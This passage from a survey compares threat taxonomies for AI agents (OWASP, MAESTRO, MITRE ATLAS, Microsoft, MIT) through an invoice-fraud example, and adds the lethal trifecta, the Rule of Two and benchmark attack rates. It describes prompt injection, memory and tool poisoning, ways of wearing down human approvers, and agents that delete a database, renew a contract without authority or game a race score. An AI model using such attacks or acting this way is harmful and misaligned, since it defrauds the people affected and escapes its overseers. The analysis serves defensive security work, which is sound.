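Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the ten risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six. They give none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or human trust. Two of these four cover spread and behaviour, where it may be hard to decide which incidents count.

The incidents also differ in kind. In the Auto-GPT case, a web page caused the agent to run an attacker's commands and break out of its container, the closed environment meant to isolate it. Sotiropoulos credits the security company Positive Security, so this was probably a demonstration by researchers. The Replit agent deleted a database with no attacker involved. Both incidents are good reasons to take a risk seriously, but they aren't evidence that criminals are exploiting it.

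### MAESTRO's seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The CSA published it in February 2025, the same month as the first version of OWASP's catalogue. Huang, who co-chairs the CSA's working groups on AI safety, compared six existing methods, including STRIDE, and concluded that they didn't adequately cover agents' unpredictability, attacks on machine-learning models or the ways agents interact. He then listed threats for each layer of his own seven-layer reference architecture.

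| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The model on which the agent is built | An attacker copies the model by querying it |
| 2. Data Operations | Databases, document look-up and other data stores | An attacker alters stored data |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The cloud or company servers that run the agent | An attacker hijacks computing power |
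| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Testing and monitoring | False monitoring data hides an attack |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI security agent |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users | A malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one |

A layer is broader than a component. Huang covers older machine-learning threats, such as working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. A company that rents its model can do little about most of the threats in layer 1. But the layers often correspond to different suppliers, so the furniture maker could use them to decide what to ask its model provider, cloud host and own developers.

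The layers can be awkward for someone starting from a component. Huang lists fifty threats within the layers, thirteen of them in layer 7. Those thirteen include tool misuse, goal manipulation and attacks on an agent's identity, although a developer might look for tool misuse under agent frameworks. Denial of service appears separately in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5. This repetition is useful if four different teams run those layers, but it lengthens the list without adding a new kind of attack.

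Huang lists no threat called memory poisoning. The forger's note is in a data store, so it belongs to layer 2, where the closest threat is data tampering, the modification of data in transit or at rest. The fit is loose because the forger never accesses the store. The agent writes the note there after reading an email.

Huang also lists five cross-layer threats: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one system to get into another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and goal misalignment that spreads from one agent to others. In his main example, an attacker uses a weakness in the servers (layer 4) to gain access to a running agent. The attacker then puts malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), and that data corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1).

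An analysis with MAESTRO has six steps: dividing the system into layers, finding threats within each layer, finding threats that cross layers, assessing the risks, planning countermeasures, and implementing and monitoring them. The third step is the best suited to finding the forger's attack. An analyst who traced the note from the email to the data store and then to the payment would see that the agent needs a check before it saves bank details and another before it pays. The cross-layer headings alone wouldn't reveal this path because they name only general kinds of attack.

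Prompt injection is a more serious omission from the layers. Huang names it only later in his article, in a part on common agent designs, as the threat to conversational agents with few constraints on what they accept. His example for task-oriented agents, which do a specific job by calling other systems, is an overload of requests. The invoice agent is task-oriented, so a reader who followed these examples would prepare it for thousands of invoices at once but not for a single invoice with a hidden instruction.

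### The dispute over T16 and T17

An analyst can use MAESTRO and OWASP's catalogue together, searching for threats through MAESTRO's layers and labelling them with OWASP's T-numbers. A playbook based on OWASP's April 2025 guide to groups of agents combines the two in this way. MAESTRO's *Overview*, part of the playbook, presents the method as a complement to OWASP's threats rather than a replacement, and calls it overkill for a single request to a model without tools, memory or autonomy.

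However, the MAESTRO playbook continues the numbering past T15 to T47, with T26 and T27 reserved, so its T16 and T17 clash with the two threats OWASP added under those numbers in December.

Sources also disagree about where the extra numbers came from. The playbook describes T16 to T47 as its own identifiers, outside the official taxonomy, but Elevate Consult's *Multi Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a consultancy's web page, attributes 25 categories to the OWASP guide itself. The reserved numbers might explain that figure, since T25 is the last number before the gap. The playbook advises organisations that discover a new threat to use a label such as "ORG-T1" until OWASP assigns an official number. Using such labels for the playbook's own additions would have prevented the clash.

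### Ten layers in MAESTRO v2

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the alliance released for open peer review on 22 June 2026, expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), a paper on the underlying reference architecture, came out on the same day and names the domains:

- Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge (layers 1 to 3)
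- Agency, Environment, and Execution (layers 4 to 7)
- Governance and Accountability (layers 8 to 10)

The second domain is the clearest change from 2025. Huang put tool misuse, goal manipulation and marketplace fraud in one layer, but the new version has four layers for what agents do and where they do it. The alliance has also developed the idea behind the old Security and Compliance layer. Governance, safety, monitoring and identity management now apply to the whole system, and the alliance calls the central control they enforce a "Trust Control Plane".

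This treatment of identity suits the invoice agent better. The agent uses credentials to read mail, query the database and make payments, so a weakness in how the company manages those credentials could affect all three.

The forger's attack would probably involve all three domains. The false note falls under knowledge, the payment under execution, and the lack of a rule about who may change bank details under governance. This classification is more useful than data tampering alone because it includes the missing rule, but it is less precise about what a developer should fix first. The reviewers may still change the draft.

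### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's steps

MITRE organises ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, by attackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as getting in (Initial Access), keeping access (Persistence) or stealing data (Exfiltration), and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS grew out of a matrix of attacks on machine learning that Microsoft, MITRE and eleven other organisations compiled in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

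Since October 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE to adapt its own matrix of attacks, which by its own count added fourteen techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. MITRE also finds techniques by studying incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE's analysts studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. They matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS, drew the sequence of each attack and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. A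 defence at a chokepoint could stop several attacks at once.

The table lists the main agent techniques in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), version 2026.07, numbered from AML.T0080 to AML.T0110. The prefix AML distinguishes them from OWASP's T-numbers.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Plants text in memory or a continuing conversation | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
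| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Changes settings that one or more agents use | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | Reads keys kept in an agent's settings | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | Finds out an agent's data sources, tools and triggers | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Sends data out through an agent's tool | September 2025 | Realized |
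| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Uses an agent's tools to search for keys and passwords | November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Plants false data where an agent's tool will find it | November 2025 | Feasible |
| AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) | Lures a web-browsing agent into harmful actions | November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | Destroys data through an agent's tool | November 2025 | Realized |
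| Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) | Starts a new agent inside the victim's systems | January 2026 | Realized |
| AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Uses the victim's agent to fetch and run commands | January 2026 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | Corrupts a tool's description, code or responses | March 2026 | Realized |

Other techniques in this range apply to both agents and other systems. They include breaking out of a container and the "rug pull", in which an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update.

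In ATLAS, the forger's attack becomes a sequence of steps. The April email fits Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), a technique whose description mentions instructions hidden in invoices. The note is the memory variant of AI Agent Context Poisoning. insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a third-party copy of that entry, lists its tactic as Persistence, which fits because one email can redirect payments for months. The June payment is the third step, made through the agent's bank tool. A defender can therefore consider three places to interrupt the attack, while an analyst who used only ASI06 would have one.

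MITRE also has separate entries for poisoned memory, a poisoned conversation, a poisoned RAG store and false data behind a tool, which OWASP groups under ASI06. If the forger had put the false account number in the supplier register instead of the agent's memory, MITRE would classify the attack as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. The difference matters for the furniture maker because an attack on the register would also defeat the fixed program that takes account numbers from it.

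MITRE's grades show whether it has recorded real attackers using a technique, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues did not provide at the launch of the Top 10. In mid-2026, MITRE still rated memory poisoning as "demonstrated", not "realized", because it had not recorded an attacker using it in a real incident. But a grade depends on what victims notice and report. A company that paid the wrong account might blame a forged email and never inspect the agent's memory, so the lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

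MITRE refined its entry on tool poisoning in July 2026. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, change its code or make it return misleading responses. Only the code attack works without influencing the model. A corrupted email tool could send the right message to the right person and secretly blind-copy the attacker. The furniture maker could scan all the text that reaches the model and still miss this, so it would also have to check the tool's code and monitor what the tool sends.

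### What ATLAS still leaves out

ATLAS changes often enough that criticism of it can go out of date within months. The October 2025 edition had fifteen tactics, and MITRE added another, Lateral Movement, at the end of that month. MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets for lateral movement because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Command and Control, the tactic for directing compromised systems from outside, has been in ATLAS since April 2024. The 2026 edition therefore includes both tactics.

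MITRE ATLAS still covers communication between agents only thinly. None of its techniques from AML.T0080 to AML.T0110 deals specifically with forged messages between agents. If an attacker faked the fraud screener's reply, the closest entry might be Impersonation, which MITRE describes as posing as a trusted person or organisation. OWASP's ASI07 and T12 fit the attack much better.

ATLAS also omits failures that involve no adversary, because each of its techniques is something an adversary does. The deletion of the Replit database resembles the technique "Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation", but nobody attacked the agent. Nor does ATLAS cover an invoice agent that misreads a decimal point and pays ten times too much. A company that relied on ATLAS alone would neglect its agent's own mistakes.

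### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* can include those mistakes because it lists failures whether or not an attacker is involved. The company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published the first version in April 2025. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts list the ways a system could fail and work out the consequences. They considered both existing agents and designs they expected to appear later.

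The team divided the failures into security and safety failures. Security is mainly about protecting a system from attackers, while safety is about preventing harm to people, whatever the cause. The team also separated failures that are new with agents from known failures that agents make worse. The new ones include agent compromise, agent impersonation and manipulation of the flow between agents. The known ones include memory poisoning, prompt injection through outside content and bypassing human approval.

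Microsoft therefore classifies the forger's note as a known security failure that has become more serious. This label doesn't show where the weakness is, but it suggests where to look for remedies, since people who have protected other systems against corrupted data may have useful experience.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), published on 4 June 2026, announced version 2.0 with seven additions:

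- Agentic supply chain compromise: a plugin, prompt template or tool from outside carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that appear to belong to the task redirect the agent's final goal.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and a coordinating agent accepts the claim.
- Visual attacks on computer-use agents: images or screen elements carry instructions for agents that operate ordinary graphical programs.
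- Session context contamination: something planted early in a long session biases later steps.
- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the standards that connect agents to tools.
- Capability disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules.

Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision: the rapid spread of open-source agent frameworks, the growth of MCP, the arrival of computer-use agents in real products, and a year of its own tests. For the first, it cites an audit of OpenClaw soon after its launch in January 2026, which found 512 vulnerabilities. For the second, it cites the 99 entries for MCP-related software added to the public register of software flaws in 2025.

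Most of the additions resemble entries in the other catalogues. Goal hijacking corresponds to ASI01 and supply chain compromise to ASI04, while capability disclosure resembles MITRE's Discover AI Agent Configuration. But the groups involved have ties to each other. Two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team and the chief technology officer of Zenity sat on the review board for OWASP's Top 10.

The forger's false statement about the bank falls under the new heading, session context contamination, if it affects only the current run, while the note that remains from April to June is memory poisoning. OWASP puts both under ASI06. The difference matters to the furniture maker because starting a fresh session removes the false statement but not the note.

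The year of tests gives the new version a firmer basis than the first, which was largely a forecast. Microsoft reports that its testers often combined memory poisoning with prompt injection, and that one successful injection could affect many later sessions. The failure they exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval. Some wore reviewers down with requests, and others divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Microsoft says the tests confirmed some of its earlier predictions and falsified others, but the announcement doesn't identify which. It also describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving the number of tests, so readers can't tell how much more common one failure was than another.

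## Sorting by component compared with sorting by harm

The catalogues from OWASP, the CSA and MITRE organize risks around the agent's parts or its attackers. Other researchers, many of them at universities or on advisory panels, sort risks by the harm they cause. Their lists usually cover AI in general, so only a small part of each deals with agents.

### Seven domains of risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest harm-centred list. It combines categories from AI risk classifications found through a literature search in a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) announced Version 4 of the database, which added nine frameworks and about 200 categories. The March 2026 edition of the 2024 paper counts 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

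Slattery and colleagues sorted most of these risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
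| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; races between developers; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

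Slattery and colleagues catalogue published categories of risk, not incidents or weaknesses in particular systems. They define a risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. This definition is broad enough to include both damage, such as money lost to fraud, and hazards that could lead to damage, such as a lack of transparency, which may never hurt anyone.

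Most of OWASP's distinctions are lost in these broader categories. Judging by the definitions, at least nine of its seventeen threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and identity spoofing, would fit in one subdomain, the one for attacks on AI systems. OWASP lists no threat for discrimination, pollution or job losses.

On average, the published classifications covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% dealt with risks from several agents acting together. These figures reflect what authors chose to write about, so they don't show how often things go wrong.

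### Misuse, malfunction and mass adoption

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give policymakers a much shorter list. World leaders asked for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The 2026 edition has eight sections on risks, in three groups:

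- Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions: reliability challenges and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

The report covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, and groups them by how the harm comes about: somebody misuses the AI, the AI fails, or so many people adopt it that the economy or society changes. Only some headings indicate who is harmed. Labour market impacts fall on workers, for example, but a cyberattack could hit anyone. Bengio and colleagues left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, to complement the work of other bodies.

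The harm-based catalogue discusses agents mainly as something that makes malfunctions worse, because an agent acts on its own and people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. An invoice agent that misreads a decimal point clearly belongs under reliability. The forged invoice is harder to place. If the forger generated it with AI, it could go under criminal activity, but a forger who typed it by hand has exploited a weakness in somebody else's AI, and none of the eight headings quite describes that.

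### Harms that build up slowly

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, tried to anticipate the damage before companies used agents widely. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: it affects the world without a person in between.
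- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another or look far ahead.

The invoice agent's task is very underspecified, since nobody tells it how to resolve a 400-euro mismatch, but the agent acts less directly because a manager approves the larger payments.

Chan and colleagues then describe three kinds of harm. Systemic and delayed harms affect whole groups of people, often long after the decisions that caused them. Collective disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to govern themselves, either because power passes to systems that nobody fully controls or because it concentrates among those who build and run them. They call the third kind "harms yet to be identified" and expect them to come from behaviour that designers did not foresee. Their example is a boat-racing game in which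 an AI system learned to circle forever collecting points instead of finishing the race.

They catalogue harms to a group or to society that become more likely as the whole system gains agency. None of the four characteristics is a part that a developer could remove, though long-term planning resembles the planning component in OWASP's diagram.

None of the three lists sorts risks purely by what people lose and who loses it. Slattery and colleagues mix hazards with harms, Bengio and colleagues group risks by how they arise, and Chan and colleagues reserve one group for harms that nobody can yet name. The lists are still much closer to a harm-centred taxonomy than OWASP's catalogue is, because a reader can look up a kind of damage in them.

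### Four routes to one loss

Suppose the furniture maker buys a saw from an English manufacturer for 50,000 pounds, and the invoice agent pays the wrong account. A full description of this event includes:

- its source, the person or fault that started it (here, a forger)
- its entry point, the component it reached first
- its path through the other components
- the action the agent took (here, the transfer)
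- the consequence
- the bearer, meaning whoever suffers that consequence.

A taxonomy that sorts by component mainly groups events by where the threat enters the system, although OWASP sometimes uses a component that the threat reaches later. A purely harm-centred taxonomy groups events by the harm that results and who suffers it.

The forger could get the money in four ways. They could hide text in the invoice to change the agent's plan, or put a false note in the agent's memory. They could also alter the manufacturer's record in the supplier register, which the agent reads through a tool, or steal the agent's key and order the payment directly.

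The altered record does the most damage. The forger has replaced the address for payment confirmations as well as the bank details, so the agent also sends the forger the name and mobile number of the manufacturer's sales clerk. The finance manager approved the payment, and her employer blames her for it. The table compares the four routes.

| Entry point | Furniture maker loses 50,000 pounds | Manufacturer doesn't get paid on time | Sales clerk's details leak | Finance manager takes the blame |
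|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: hidden text in the invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memory: false note about the bank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tools: altered supplier record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity: stolen key | Yes | Yes | No | No, because nobody asked her |

All four components lead to the same loss for the furniture maker, and one altered record causes four harms to four different parties. The relation between components and harms is therefore many-to-many, so no rule can translate the headings of one taxonomy into those of the other. It is impossible to tell who lost what just from knowing that the attack came through memory, or which component to repair just from knowing that 50,000 pounds is missing.

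A company has to record the component and the harm together for each failure, because two separate lists don't show which components led to which harms. Suppose a company has recorded twenty failures. Ten entered through memory and ten through tools, and ten of the twenty lost money while the other ten leaked personal data. Every memory failure might have lost money and every tool failure leaked data, or each component might have caused five losses and five leaks. The totals are the same either way, but an insurer that covers only stolen money would insist on memory controls in the first case and have no reason to prefer them in the second.

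### Controls, owners and threats that do not apply

The rows of the matrix show where an engineer can intervene, which the heading "financial loss" does not. Suppose the bank agrees to accept transfers from the agent's key only if they go to accounts in the supplier register. This stops the attacks that use the hidden text, the false note and the stolen key, because they all need an account that isn't in the register. It doesn't stop the attack that uses the altered record, because the forger's account is now in the register. To prevent that, the furniture maker needs to control who may edit supplier records, for example by requiring a phone call to a known number before any change of bank details.

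Components also tend to have owners. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates agents that a company runs on its own infrastructure from agents that a provider runs for it. A company that runs its own agent manages the software that runs it, its credentials and its access controls. When a provider runs the agent, responsibility for securing the service often shifts to the provider, but the company still decides which data the agent may reach and how much authority it has. If the furniture maker knows that a threat enters through credentials, it can check its contract to see who has to fix the problem. A privacy breach or a late payment has no such owner because several parties may have contributed to it.

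The same guide recommends starting a threat model with separate components because this is easier than starting with a broad system. OpenAI suggests beginning with credentials, the agent's runtime environment, the points that authorise its requests, and its tools. This is practical advice from a vendor, without measurements, but it matches how OWASP's contributors worked.

Developers can also use a component index to rule threats out. When the furniture maker replaces the fraud screener with a fixed program, three of OWASP's threats no longer apply. Developers can rarely rule out a harm heading this way, because almost any agent that can pay suppliers can cause a financial loss, however they build it.

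### Severity, outsiders and lawful use

Memory poisoning is classed as T1 whether the false note costs the furniture maker 50 pounds or 50,000. The severity depends on what the agent can do when it relies on the note, which is outside the memory component. OpenAI offers two measures that help assess severity. An agent's "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with all controls in force. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

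The second measure is easy to calculate for the invoice agent. If the manager approves only payments above 1,000 pounds and the bank allows 60 transfers a day, the agent can send out 60,000 pounds in a day without another decision. That is more than the cost of the saw, even though each payment is small. The figure is the same whether the attack came through planning, memory or tools. A thief with the stolen key could take more, because large payments would also go through without the manager's approval.

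Harm-centred lists don't automatically include severity ratings either. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository does not capture how likely or severe its risks are. A heading such as fraud, unlike "memory poisoning", names something a company can measure in pounds, but the company still has to measure it.

The people outside the company are easier to overlook. OWASP writes for those who build and defend agents, and they will naturally think first about their own employer's losses. Two of the four parties in the matrix, the manufacturer and its sales clerk, never chose to use the agent. OWASP mentions outsiders in some scenarios. In one, an attacker plants incorrect refund policies in a memory that several customer-service agents share, causing financial loss and disputes with customers. But a reader finds these customers only by looking up memory poisoning. Chan and colleagues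 make such "unconsidered stakeholders" one of their main concerns, so someone who starts from their paper would ask about the customers before the memory.

An agent can also do harm while every component works as intended and nobody breaks the law. Suppose the furniture maker tells its agent to pay small suppliers on the last day their contracts allow. This is a sensible way to hold on to cash, and one delayed payment does little damage. But if twenty customers who each owe a small workshop 5,000 pounds all start paying a month later, the workshop goes a month without 100,000 pounds and may not be able to pay its staff. None of OWASP's seventeen threats covers this case. There is no attacker, and the agents are not misaligned, because they do exactly what their owners want.

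Chan and colleagues give a real example of harm that accumulates like this, citing evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each decision might seem unimportant, and the damage appears only in the total. Similarly, a company that replaces an accounts clerk with a reliable agent has no security problem, but many such replacements could together harm the labour market. Bengio and colleagues found no early evidence of an effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

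OWASP can reasonably answer that late payments and lost jobs are not security problems, and that a security catalogue covering them would be too long to use. This is a good reason to limit the catalogue's scope, but not a good reason for a company to treat it as a complete account of what its agent could do to people.

### Faults that exist only in combinations

The most serious difficulty for a component index is a risk that doesn't come from a fault in any single component. OpenAI describes an invoice agent of its own that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, so every component would permit the payment, but the company never authorised the agent to sign a new contract. A team that inspected the payment tool, the spending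 limit and the supplier list separately would find nothing wrong.

Checking combinations instead of components takes a lot of work because the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, while an agent with twenty tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. These counts don't include the order in which the agent uses the tools, which can also matter. Sending an email may be harmless before the agent reads a secret but is dangerous afterward.

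*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) avoids most of this counting by considering properties of tools instead of particular tools. The three properties are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

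Suppose that three of the agent's ten tools read private data, three bring in outside text, four can send something out, and none does more than one of these. The attack needs one tool of each kind, so no single tool or pair is enough, but 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 of the 120 possible sets of three are. Removing one of the four sending tools still leaves 27. To prevent the attack entirely, the team has to remove or restrict every tool of one kind, such as all three that bring in outside text. The team can work this out by answering three yes-or-no questions about each tool, thirty in all, without examining each of the 120 sets.

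Tools often have more than one property. An email reader gives access to private messages and also brings in text from strangers, so adding a second tool that can send data completes the trifecta. Willison also describes a tool that had all three properties by itself. The official GitHub connector for agents could read private repositories and public issues that anyone may file, and it could publish changes where outsiders could see them. In that case, checking each tool separately would have been enough to find the risk, provided that the person checking knew which properties to look for.

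Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The list shows that the problem recurs, but not what share of agents have it. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A vendor can block a route in its own product, but it can't control what happens when a user connects that product to somebody else's tools, which MCP makes easy.

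### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and changes its terms. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a fresh session, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable way of checking them.

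Property C is broader than Willison's third property, which matters for the invoice agent. The forger wants money, not data, so a team that looked only for ways to leak private data could miss the fraudulent payment. Under Meta's rule, somebody has to approve the payment because the agent reads a stranger's invoice (A), has access to the company's bank (B) and can make a transfer (C).

Meta illustrates the options with an email assistant, and the furniture maker has equivalent ones. Its agent could keep B and C but accept invoices only from suppliers who have logged in to a portal. It could keep A and C and lose access to the bank, which would be safe but defeat its purpose. Or it could keep A and B, reading the invoice and checking it against company records, while a person or a fixed program releases the money. This last option suits the job best, because reading and checking invoices is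 most of the work.

Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison identified one of its weaknesses. Commenting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent with no access to private data can still do damage if a stranger can tell it what to change. For example, if an agent reads product reviews and edits the furniture maker's public website, a hostile review could get it to publish insults about a competitor. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns that an agent that satisfies it can still fail, such as when a user confirms a warning without reading it. This limitation is significant because Microsoft's testers exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other kind of failure.

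The rule applies within a session, but long-term memory carries text between sessions, so a false note saved in April is still there in June. The note is a stranger's text, and the agent has property A as soon as it retrieves it, even if the June session contains no outside document and appears to have only B and C. Unless a team labels stored notes by their origin, it will miss them when it applies the rule. Messages between agents can cause the same problem. If the fraud screener reads outside documents and the invoice agent can reach the bank and pay, each may satisfy the rule separately, but a message from one to the other brings all three properties together.

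### Can either list repair itself?

Some component catalogues already include entries on combinations, such as MAESTRO's cross-layer threats and OWASP's cascading failures. A team reading these entries is reminded to look beyond single components, but the entries cover only broad kinds of failure, so the team must still find the dangerous combinations itself. Willison and Meta offer a test, which is more useful because a developer can apply it to a particular set of tools. However, the test covers only one family of attacks, so it would not catch the lapsed subscription, which involves no attacker.

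A better answer is that the fault lies in using a catalogue as a checklist. OWASP's contributors started from a diagram, which shows connections as well as parts. OpenAI advises teams to model the pieces separately and then trace the path from untrusted text to a consequential action, looking for an independent barrier along the way. A team that did this for the saw would still be using components, but it would follow the altered record from the register to the look-up tool and on to the bank, and would probably notice that nobody checks the record.

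Harm-centred lists are less useful for showing an engineer where to intervene. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. For the invoice agent, the checklist would bring up fraud, privacy and overreliance, which all deserve attention, but it would not help the team choose between protecting the memory store and protecting the key.

Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by cause. They record whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option, which gives 27 possible codes. All four routes to the 50,000 pounds would probably receive the same code, since in each case a human acted on purpose after the furniture maker had deployed the agent. They note that the scheme simplifies risks that arise from people and AI interacting.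 It is useful for comparing broad policies, such as rules for developers and rules for users, but too coarse for locating a fault inside an agent.

### Putting both indexes in one table

OpenAI's guide from August 2026 comes close to a joint index. Its table lists eight kinds of attack or failure, what can happen in each case, and what the security team should verify. For context and memory poisoning, the harmful influence persists across tasks or users, and the team should verify that stored context cannot silently redirect sensitive actions. For tool misuse, approved capabilities combine to produce an effect the business did not intend, so the team should check whole chains of actions as well as single calls.

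Each row therefore connects a weakness, a consequence and a control, which neither OWASP's list of threats nor the MIT repository's domains does. The categories, which OpenAI calls illustrative, don't all have the same basis. Memory poisoning is an attack on a component, while the disclosure of sensitive data is a consequence that could follow from several of the other rows. The table also has no column for who is harmed. It mentions users, but most of its consequences are problems for the company that runs the agent, and a team could work through all eight rows without thinking of the unpaid manufacturer.

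A joint index could also help safety and security teams work together. According to Help Net Security, OWASP argues that the two can no longer work separately on systems that act autonomously on live company data, because restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from both its own mistakes and an attacker's instructions. A safety team might start from the financial loss column and a security team from the tools row, and both would reach the same cell and the same control.

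A universal table would be unwieldy, because crossing OWASP's seventeen threats with the repository's 24 subdomains gives 408 cells, many of them empty or irrelevant to any given agent. A table for one agent is far smaller. The furniture maker's had sixteen cells, which the team could fill in in one meeting if someone who deals with suppliers and staff joined the engineers.

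## Controlled experiments on attacks against agent components

A table of components against harms shows which routes to a loss are possible, but not which are easy for an attacker. Experiments can help show this. Researchers plant hostile content at one component of a test agent and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attack reached its stated goal.

OWASP names memory and tools as the two key attack vectors in agents. If components are separate points of attack, an attack should work when it enters through only one of them, and a defence at that component should stop it. A fair comparison of two components must also hold the model, task, attacker's skill and intended harm constant, which few experiments do.

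### Agent Security Bench

The earliest broad comparison, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 13 models in ten simulated agents, for jobs such as system administration and online retail. The researchers gave the agents 50 ordinary tasks and added 400 attack tools, such as one for wiping data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the attacker's tool, wherever the attack entered.

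The attacks entered at four places. Some added text to the user's request, and others hid it in a tool's output. Memory poisoning put false plans in the database of past tasks that the agent consults. The planning attack put examples of corrupted plans in the developer's instructions and a trigger in the user's request to activate them. A mixed attack combined attacks on the request, the tool output and the memory.

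| Entry point | Average of 13 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 72.68% | 60.35% | 90.75% | 51.10% |
| Tool output | 27.55% | 62.45% | 59.70% | 6.40% |
| Memory | 7.92% | 10.00% | 19.75% | 25.65% |
| Planning examples | 42.12% | 100.00% | 17.50% | 19.00% |
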